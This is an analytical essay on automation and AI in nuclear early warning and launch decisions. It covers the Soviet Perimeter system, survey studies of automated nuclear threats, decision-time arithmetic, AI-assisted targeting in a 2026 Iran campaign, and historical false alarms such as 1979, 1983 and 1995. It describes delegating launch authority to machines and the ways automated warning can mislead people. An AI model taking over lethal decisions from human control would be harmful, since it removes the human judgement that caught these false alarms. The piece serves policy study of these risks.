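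Perimeter was only partly automatic, since the officer in the bunker remained in the chain. It also waited for actual explosions, so a false satellite warning like Petrov's could not have set it off by itself. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that it made hasty decisions less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and he was killed. On this view, automating the last step reduces the pressure to launch on warning.

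A "dead hand" system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but did little to deter American ones. More recently, the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand. Supporters of such systems point to hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, which might destroy a command network before it could respond. Few scholars agree with them, and even relative optimists about nuclear automation usually want a person to make the decision to launch.

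### Making a nuclear threat believable

Automation might also help a state coerce others. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. But that risk doesn't affect a computer's decision unless somebody programs it to. A leader who hands over the decision could therefore make the threat more believable by giving up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

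*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether people find a nuclear threat more convincing when AI systems, rather than a leader, control the launch. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps the final decision, while in the other he announces that AI systems will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

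In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one of the two versions. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing the line, depending on the version.

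In the automated version, a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and that wording may have exaggerated the contrast. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it and repeated the survey in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable. The effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

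In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions, in random order. Their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, but they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, so greater credibility does not seem to explain the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an automated system would make a retreat easier to explain to voters.

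The results are reasonable evidence that automation can make people more cautious in a hypothetical crisis, though they do not establish why. They also depend on the respondents knowing that the system was switched on. A real target government might not know this and would have to decide whether to believe the claim.

A leader who gains credibility this way gives up control, and nuclear war may become more likely even if deterrence improves. Suppose that under human control the target crosses the line half the time, and the threatening state then carries out its threat one time in ten, so the overall chance of nuclear use is 5 per cent. Now suppose that automation persuades the target to cross only one time in five, but the computer fires nine times in ten when the target crosses and has a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake when the target does not. The chance of nuclear use rises to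 nearly 19 per cent. With these invented numbers, automation would be safer only if the target crossed less than 5 per cent of the time, and nothing in the surveys suggests that crossings would become that rare.

The British public seemed to see part of this danger. In the 2023 survey, they rated the chance of a mistaken launch more than 13 points higher for the automated version, although the MPs saw no such difference. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident might even help the state making the threat, by giving its target another reason to back down.

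Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) do not recommend automated systems like Dead Hand. Their August essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describes Dead Hand as fundamentally defensive but warns that a state could use similar automation to protect a conquest. The automation might then deter NATO from intervening and still make the original invasion more tempting.

### Which states would take the risk

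Horowitz argues that leaders generally dislike limiting their own options, but his work with Schwartz shows what they might gain by doing so. His 2026 article combines a model of how people come to trust a technology with a prediction about which states will use it dangerously, offering a way to judge when caution will prevail.

The model compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works. In the early period, users expect more from the technology than it can deliver. If warning software is right nine times in ten and officers treat it as right 99 times in 100, they will miss errors they could have caught. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous for strategic stability. Militaries may trust software with early warning too soon, or take risks in a crisis because they overestimate what their surveillance can detect.

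After disappointments or accidents, people may trust a technology less than its reliability warrants. Officers who remember the software's early failures might ignore it even after engineers have made it right 99 times in 100. Horowitz compares this trust gap to that of Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. In nuclear warning, the danger would be that officers disregard software that has correctly identified an alarm as false.

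As users gain experience, their beliefs about the software come closer to how it performs, a period Horowitz calls calibration. They are then least likely to trust it too much or to reject it when it could help. In his account, not every technology passes neatly through the three periods. DVD players, for example, improved steadily without much of a cycle, and a bad accident can set adoption back. He also thinks a little excess distrust might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

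Officers who use nuclear warning systems may struggle to calibrate their trust in them, because they would need to learn from results. They can discover that a system produces false alarms, but without a real attack they cannot check whether it would recognise one. Frequent software updates make this harder, since each new version may behave differently from the one they know. Rival states may also be at different stages of this learning, so one side could be suitably cautious while the other is overconfident.

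The argument also rests on Horowitz's prediction that governments unsure of their second-strike capability will automate more. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from unreliable automation, while one that fears a first strike may accept more errors in return for speed. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon expose most second-strike forces. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once across a large country and hit them before they moved, and small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. But Geist and Lohn warned that a tracking system could frighten governments even if it only looked capable.

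The model predicts that the United States will be cautious. American officials have promised to keep people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2016 the general in charge of the bomber force said that the new B-21 would carry a crew. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than uses in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

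Horowitz thinks Russia is more likely to take risks because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He links this to Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose readiness is disputed. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation relatively tempting because they may see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable.

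The type of government may also matter. Autocrats who distrust their own officers might like a system that needs fewer of them, although some will be as reluctant to give power to a machine as to an officer. This makes the main prediction hard to test, because North Korea is both an autocracy and a vulnerable nuclear power. Horowitz says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

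Russia poses a further problem for the model because, in the Estonian scenario, it has a reason to automate other than fear for its second-strike capability. Even if its arsenal were entirely secure, an automated threat might help it keep the territory it had taken.

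## Does faster detection give leaders more time or less?

Horowitz hopes that software could restore some of the time leaders lose to faster missiles, while Johnson expects them to end up with less. Their disagreement is easier to examine if the decision window is written as a subtraction:

*W* = *F* − (*d* + *a* + *c* + *e*)

Here *F* is the weapon's flight time, *d* is the time sensors need to detect it, *a* is the time analysts need to assess what the sensors have found, *c* is the time it takes to reach and brief whoever decides, and *e* is the time an order needs to take effect. Faster software mainly reduces *a*. How much time leaders gain depends on how large *a* was and on whether anything else changes in response.

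### Four time budgets

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes minute by minute how the United States would respond to a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles. An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot plumes about one minute after launch. By minute 4, warning teams must report how confident they are that North America is under threat. Officials spend the next six minutes reaching the president, connecting advisers and briefing him.

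Russian warheads start landing at minute 27. Sending the launch order takes about three minutes, the crews need two more to authenticate it and prepare the missiles, and firing them takes another five. The president therefore has to decide by minute 17 to launch the whole land-based force before the warheads land. Earlier steps use up the first ten minutes (1 + 3 + 6), which leaves seven minutes to decide.

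Three other weapons leave less time:

| Weapon | Flight time | Time for other steps | Window | Most that instant assessment could return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, Russia to United States | 27 min | 20 min | 7 min | 3 min |
| Submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory | 10 min | 20 min | None | 3 min, still no window |
| Ballistic missile, India–Pakistan | 5 min | 4 min before anyone calls the leader | 1 min to call, decide and respond | 3 min |
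| High-flying anti-ship missile | 3 min | 100 sec | 80 sec | 40 sec |

The second and third rows use Blair's figures for the American steps, and the last row uses the invented figures for the warship in the first section.

Some of the seven minutes in the first row may pass before the attack is confirmed. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, reports that American procedure requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. In Blair's timeline, ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. A president who waits for radar confirmation may have two minutes left, close to NTI's estimate of "at best 2-3 minutes".

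Software could speed up the first assessment. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes comparing a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of earlier launches, and looking for unusual readings that reveal a faulty sensor. But software can't help a ground radar see a missile that is still below its horizon, so an independent sensor in space might help more. The six minutes of calls and briefings are partly an organisational problem. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real events.

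Leaders would have even less time in the submarine case. NTI puts the flight time at about ten minutes in the most extreme scenario. Even if assessment and communication took no time, detecting the missile and emptying the silos would take 11 minutes.

In South Asia, short missile flight times limit how much warning leaders can get. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated that a missile could cross between India and Pakistan in as little as 300 seconds. A year later, in *When early warning is no warning*, they argued that early-warning systems there had "no significant utility" and would increase the danger of inadvertent nuclear war, and that both countries should agree not to install any. Flight times for cruise missiles vary more. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives two to five minutes for India's supersonic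 BrahMos to reach Pakistani territory, but ten to fifteen for Pakistan's slower missiles to reach India, which is at least long enough for a hotline call.

An anti-ship missile that skims the waves leaves less time than the high-flying one in the table. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at five metres only when it is within about 28 kilometres. At Mach 2.8, the lower speed given for the BrahMos, the missile would arrive in about 30 seconds. That is too little time for the crew to deliberate usefully, so they have to decide beforehand whether to put the ship's defences in automatic mode.

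### What can take the minutes back

Engineers are also improving the weapons. Chambers and colleagues warned that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles could shorten the time available for a response, and that systems to detect and track them were many years away. Stealth can reduce that time more than speed does. Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles, fired from submarines off the American coast, would probably escape detection for their whole flight. Leaders would then have no time to respond before impact, even if the missiles were slow.

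Leaders can also lose the time gained from faster detection if a rival prepares faster. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, argues that military advantage is moving from firepower to the speed of decisions, and that a side with a shorter targeting cycle gives its opponent less opportunity to adapt. She offers no data, but simple arithmetic supports her argument. Suppose a rival needs 48 hours to prepare a strike, and a government needs 12 to notice and understand the preparations. The government has 36 hours left before the rival is ready. If AI cuts the rival's preparations to 12 hours and the government's analysis to four, the government has only eight hours left, even though its analysis is three times as fast.

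Launch-on-warning plans add their own deadline. A 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, suggests that a "fire on warning" doctrine was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit the silos before the American missiles could launch (National Security Archive, 2019). Because there would be so little time to decide, planners considered making the decision almost automatic.

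That deadline applies only to weapons that an attack would destroy. American submarines at sea could retaliate later, and in Blair's timeline they begin firing at minute 35 or after, when Russian warheads have already landed. Chambers and colleagues point out that a president may take as long as he likes, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert*, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, went further and said that hair-trigger alert is "not a thing". He is right that nothing forces a launch, but a president who heard that hundreds of missiles would be destroyed in ten minutes might feel forced to launch them.

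Commanders may also use the saved time to act sooner. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in operations "left of launch", disabling an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground by sabotage, cyberattack or an air strike. Warning then depends on predicting a launch instead of observing one. A prediction can come days earlier, a far bigger gain than three minutes, but it is less certain. The magazine reports that a product from the contractor Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate, though the predictions were presumably of very different kinds.

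Chambers and colleagues also recommend better warning before a launch, but their aim is to let officials develop options and start consulting earlier. Depending on the president, two extra days of warning from the same indicator could therefore lead to longer deliberation or to a strike two days sooner.

### Where deciding is the bottleneck

Runaway speed is most likely where deciding takes longer than the weapon takes to arrive. Suppose each side in an exchange takes ten minutes to decide and its missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, so each move takes 40 minutes. If machines cut the decision to one second, each move still takes about 30 minutes, and the exchange speeds up by only about a third.

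Now suppose the weapon is a cyberattack that takes one second to arrive. Cutting each decision from ten minutes to one second raises the number of possible moves from about six an hour to 1,800. Short-range drone fights and electronic warfare are closer to this case, which is consistent with where Altmann and Sauer expect trouble.

Governments whose missile forces are far apart have much less reason to answer an attack within seconds. They usually gain by waiting to see what a limited attack has hit, and the forces that survive an overwhelming attack can still retaliate. But a fast exchange could start a slower nuclear one if, as in Johnson's example, malicious code spread into a nuclear network and leaders took it for the prelude to a first strike.

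Political authorisation can also be the slowest step. In the India–Pakistan crisis of 2025, India's government took nearly two weeks to authorise strikes on 7 May, according to War on the Rocks, and its forces then acted quickly. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* claims that the time for early deliberation in the region has shrunk dramatically. This claim is hard to reconcile with India's two weeks, though it may be true for the side that has to react.

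### The price of stopping early

Extra time is valuable if someone uses it to check the warning. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for when to stop checking, the sequential probability ratio test. The observer keeps checking until the evidence for one of two explanations exceeds the evidence for the other by a set margin.

Suppose an attack and a false alarm are equally likely at the start. Real attacks are much rarer than this, which changes the odds considerably. Each look at the signal is independent and gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. An officer who takes three looks and goes with the majority will be wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. If he instead waits until one answer is five looks ahead of the other, he will need 8.3 looks on average, less than three times as many, and will make about 99 per cent fewer errors, being wrong about 0.1 per cent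 of the time.

If each look takes a minute, an officer with seven minutes will reach a lead of five only 59 per cent of the time. Otherwise he has to act on weaker evidence or let the deadline pass. Software that halves the time per look raises his chance of reaching that lead to 92 per cent, even though the missile arrives no later. This is probably the best argument for faster assessment.

The officer could instead use the same software to take his three looks in 90 seconds and report early, but he would be just as likely to be wrong as before. His superiors would have another minute and a half to discuss the warning, but it would be less reliable than the one he could have given them.

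The calculation also assumes that the looks are independent. If they all come from one satellite that is registering reflected sunlight as a rocket plume, the eighth look repeats the error in the first. A computer that processed a hundred readings a minute from that satellite could calculate a very high probability of attack without having any new evidence. The American rule requiring detection by two physical principles gives partial protection, because sunlight that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not cause one in a radar.

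### Warning and interpretation

Leaders can detect a military movement without knowing what it means. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. Taiwan could detect the ships and aircraft, but its neighbours still had to work out whether Beijing was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing for war.

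Machines speed up detection and classification much more than they speed up the interpretation of a warning. Governments have to consult allies and weigh motives, and they often need to see what the other side does next, which faster computers can't bring forward. If producing a warning takes 30 minutes and interpreting it takes six hours, producing it ten times faster saves 27 minutes, or about 7 per cent of the total.

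In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American official Chris McGuire argues that AI should be used throughout nuclear command and control, but that only the president should decide whether to use the weapons. Detections have to be interpreted before the president decides, which complicates this popular division of labour. Software could determine what he believes is happening even if he keeps sole authority to launch.

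Governments usually act before they have fully interpreted a signal. As RSIS points out, they need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion. An earlier warning can therefore lead them to take precautions earlier, while the signal's meaning is still unclear.

Those precautions can set off the chain of alerts that Bracken described, and they also make the original question harder to answer. If Taiwan's neighbours respond to an exercise by sending ships to sea and Beijing then sends more aircraft, analysts trying to explain the exercise must also explain the extra aircraft, and they may not realise that Beijing sent them in response to their own side's ships.

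Quietly recalling staff from leave carries less of this risk than putting a fleet to sea, because the rival may never notice and the government can easily reverse it. RSIS suggests asking, before any response, whether others will see it, whether it can be undone, and whether it creates commitments or closes off later options. The commentary has no data on how often precautions backfire, so its argument is mainly a reason not to assume that every minute saved gives leaders another minute to understand the situation.

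### Targeting tempo in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, provides some evidence of how saved time is used. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). That was about three times the campaign's daily average, based on the White House total reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Caine also said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, so a prepared list probably accounts for much of the opening pace.

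Official claims about speed are harder to interpret. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools turn work that took hours and sometimes days "into seconds", and that people always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name the tools. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) told Congress that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The first figure may refer to single steps, such as finding a launcher in an image, and the second may refer to coordinating a strike. Neither official explained how these changes were measured.

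Planning an air campaign takes much more than finding targets. Georgetown University's CSET describes a decades-old 72-hour cycle for planning each day's flights and thinks AI could help shorten that cycle. It sees access to data, often buried in slides and individual units' spreadsheets, as a bigger obstacle than the software.

Claims from outside the government go further. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no baseline. Cooper himself said in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) that the effort was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which had no such software. CSIS has better evidence of labour savings. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell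 of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* and the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, the Washington Post reported that Maven, using Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. A source told the Post that this had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". Stanley's statement confirms that Maven supported the strikes but does not mention Claude.

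Some of the saved time went to protecting aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told senators that a small team had used AI to pass highly classified intelligence to drones and other aircraft at risk over Iran, according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*.

None of this shows that the president decided faster. He gave the final order at 15:38 on 27 February, after a month of moving forces into place, and the first strikes came more than nine and a half hours later. He could choose his own deadline because he was not responding to a missile in flight. The campaign is good evidence that staffs can process targets quickly once a leader has chosen war, but it provides very little evidence of how a leader would handle a warning of incoming attack.

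Iran's leaders were closer to that position. Caine said that American cyber and space units acted first, to disrupt Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. Iran had weeks of general warning from the military build-up, but probably very little usable warning of the attack itself. It still launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days, according to DefenseScoop. Its forces may have been following orders written in advance. A nuclear-armed state that expected a similar attack would have reason to write such orders too.

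## Why an ambiguous signal can bring a disproportionate response

A government that has written its orders in advance still has to decide how strong a warning must be before its forces carry them out. The required strength depends on how likely the government already thought an attack was and on what it stands to lose by being wrong. A weak signal can therefore bring a drastic response even when everyone involved reasons correctly.

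### What an alarm is worth

When attacks are rare, even an accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 quiet periods. If an attack comes in one of every 100,000 periods, then 100 million periods contain 1,000 attacks, and the sensor catches 990 of them. It also gives about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An officer who hears the alarm may still feel 99 per cent sure that missiles are coming.

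In a crisis, the government may put the chance of attack at one in 100. Out of 100,000 such periods, 1,000 include an attack and 99,000 do not, so the sensor gives 990 true alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm from the same sensor now means a 91 per cent chance of attack.

Statisticians call the starting figure the base rate, or prior. This sensor's alarm is 990 times as likely to sound during an attack as in a quiet period, so an alarm multiplies any prior odds by 990. The table shows the result in six situations.

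| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm, normal times | 1% |
| One alarm, crisis | 91% |
| One alarm, crisis in which false alarms are ten times as common | 50% |
| Two alarms, normal times, independent sensors | 91% |
| Two alarms, normal times, one in ten false alarms shared | 9% |
| Two alarms, normal times, all false alarms shared | 1% |

If a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds of attack are multiplied by 990 again, and the chance of attack rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. If both sensors take their data from one faulty feed, the chance is still 1 per cent, although the officer now sees the alarm on two screens. Even slight dependence removes most of the gain from a second sensor. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, two alarms mean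 only a 9 per cent chance of attack.

If one model classified the data from both a satellite and a radar, the two sources could become less independent. Their displays might then agree more often but provide weaker evidence that a warning was correct.

If a second, independent sensor should have detected the missiles by now but has not, the probability of a real attack in a crisis falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. But in the first minutes, a ground radar cannot detect missiles that are still below its horizon, so the lack of a detection is not evidence against an attack.

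### How sure a government has to be

Schelling's rule for striking first also works for acting on a warning. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_M the cost of failing to act on a real attack. With *p* as the chance of attack, acting is the better choice once

*p* > C_F/(C_F + C_M)

If a government is sure its submarines could retaliate after any attack, waiting does relatively little harm, so C_M is small, say 10. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, so C_F is enormous, say 990. The bar for launching is then 99 per cent, and the crisis alarm, at 91 per cent, does not reach it. If the government comes to believe that a first strike would destroy most of its forces, C_M rises to, say, 330. The bar drops to 75 per cent, and the same alarm clears it. The government may also raise its prior, since a rival that could disarm it has more reason to attack.

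A milder response is justified at a lower probability of attack. Starting the engines of a bomber fleet in a false alarm wastes some fuel and sleep, while leaving the bombers on the ground during an attack could lose them all. If these losses are valued at 1 and 99, starting the engines is justified once the probability of attack reaches 1 per cent. An ordinary peacetime alarm just about meets that threshold, so the precaution can be sensible even when it looks far out of proportion to the evidence. However, the rival may see it and have to judge whether it is preparation for an attack.

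The rule leaves out the option of waiting for another reading, which a short decision window takes away.

### Where ambiguous signals come from

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception* describes a spiral in which two states arm because each fears the other. Each knows its own motives are defensive and assumes the other side knows this too, so it takes the other's preparations as a sign of hostility. Each round raises both sides' prior expectation of hostility, so the next radar contact looks more threatening than the last.

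Jervis contrasted this spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the other side really is aggressive and concessions encourage it. Europe before 1914 arguably fits the spiral model, and Hitler's Germany fits the deterrence model. A troop movement looks much the same in both cases, so a government that assumes it is in a spiral may fail to respond to a real attack, while one that assumes it faces an aggressor may provoke a frightened neighbour.

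In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Posen argued that NATO's plans for a conventional war could have threatened Soviet nuclear forces without anyone intending it. The submarine hunt that Talmadge studied is one example. Another is an air campaign against Soviet radars and air defences, which NATO would have wanted so its aircraft could fly safely behind the front. The same raids would have made it harder for Moscow to see nuclear bombers coming. Even if Soviet sensors had reported every raid accurately, the leadership could still have been unsure whether NATO was fighting a conventional war or preparing a nuclear one. The argument is untested because the war did not happen.

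Since then, more equipment has come to serve both nuclear and conventional war, including American early-warning satellites. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he pointed out that some communications satellites also carry orders for both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy in a conventional war would have good military reasons to attack either kind of satellite, and Washington might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Destroying a warning satellite would make Washington more inclined to expect a nuclear strike, and would also remove a sensor that could have shown that no missiles were coming.

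In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a nuclear warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is mildly reassuring, but it was only a partial test. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a disarming strike to follow. Moscow could interpret a similar attack by the United States very differently.

During the Cold War, the American warning procedure could treat a crisis itself as evidence of an attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account of how the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, judged a threat. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence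 would already supply one of the two, so a false alarm from a single sensor could supply the other. NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Taken literally, these rules mean that a radar failure during a crisis could have led to high confidence in an attack even if no sensor had detected a missile.

A crisis makes attack more likely, so it is reasonable to treat intelligence as evidence. But a general expectation of war does not confirm that missiles are in the air.

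### 1979 and 1980

The best-documented false alarms are American. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference call through which an alarm could rise. Duty officers first discussed it in a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

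On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. If the attack had been real, the land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide, according to the memoir of Robert Gates, then a White House aide. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

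The alarm ended because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it ended after six minutes, while the National Security Archive says NORAD reached its verdict after eight. The missiles on the screens were simulated, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, found that test data had entered the live warning computers by mistake. Many accounts say that a technician loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test software's output reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Gates's memoir also says that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake President Carter that night, but documents released in 2020 have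 cast doubt on this.

This was close to the shared-fault case in the table. Three command posts agreed because one computer system fed them all, and the data looked realistic because its designers had meant it to resemble a Soviet attack.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked much less convincing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes it minute by minute. SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. After six minutes, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

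The cause was a failed chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen showed no missiles because it received its data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered a standing procedure at Pacific Command, and its airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander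 had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later, NORAD's engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. A program installed to catch a repeat did not catch it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

Submarine missiles left much less time. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning and afterwards wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). An earlier alarm had been easier to dismiss. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute conference set off by a computer mistake at a radar that should have been among the last to detect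 an attack. The earlier sensors had detected nothing, so an attack was unlikely from the start.

### 1983, 1995 and 2022

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported one American missile and then four more, but it had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives a best guess of 11 minutes for how long Soviet or Russian leaders would have to decide about an attack by land-based missiles if they waited for both satellites and radars. Petrov, the duty officer, used only a few of those minutes before telling his superiors that the alarm was false. The radars later confirmed that nothing was coming, and nobody is known to have prepared a launch.

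The evidence for the Petrov incident is thinner than for the American cases because it is mostly recollections published after the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them Petrov's own. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them. Barrett and colleagues rank the incident as roughly equal to a threat assessment conference that went no further.

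They rank the Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995 higher, and know of no other false alarm that led a president to consider launching. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association. The best guess is that leaders have effectively no time to decide when a submarine attacks from close to Russia. Yeltsin nevertheless waited several minutes, until the radars showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

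The claim that he activated the system rests mainly on his own word, so it is unclear how close he came to a decision. Good relations with Washington probably helped, since few people in Moscow expected a surprise attack that winter.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crossed the border and came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from launch and that the missile spent three minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace. India took two days to acknowledge the launch and at first blamed it on a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

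Pakistan did not fire back. Bloomberg reported at the time that its forces had prepared a similar missile but held it because something seemed wrong. A single missile that hits nothing of value looks more like an accident than an attack, just as five missiles seemed to Petrov too few for an attack. But the missile had landed before any leader could decide on a response, so the lack of damage may have mattered more than anyone's judgement. The border was also fairly calm. In May 2025, when the two countries were striking each other's air bases, the same malfunction would have looked like another attack.

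### The dispute over Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders may have suspected that it was cover for a real attack, even though no sensor had failed.

A speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that in 1981 the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike. Its officers worked from lists of warning signs, and some parts of the exercise matched them. The National Security Archive mentions new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and slips of the tongue in which participants called bomber sorties nuclear "strikes".

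American intelligence first played down the danger. A secret 1990 review for the president concluded instead that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger", quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The review noted that Soviet forces had raised their readiness and suspended air traffic during the exercise, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*.

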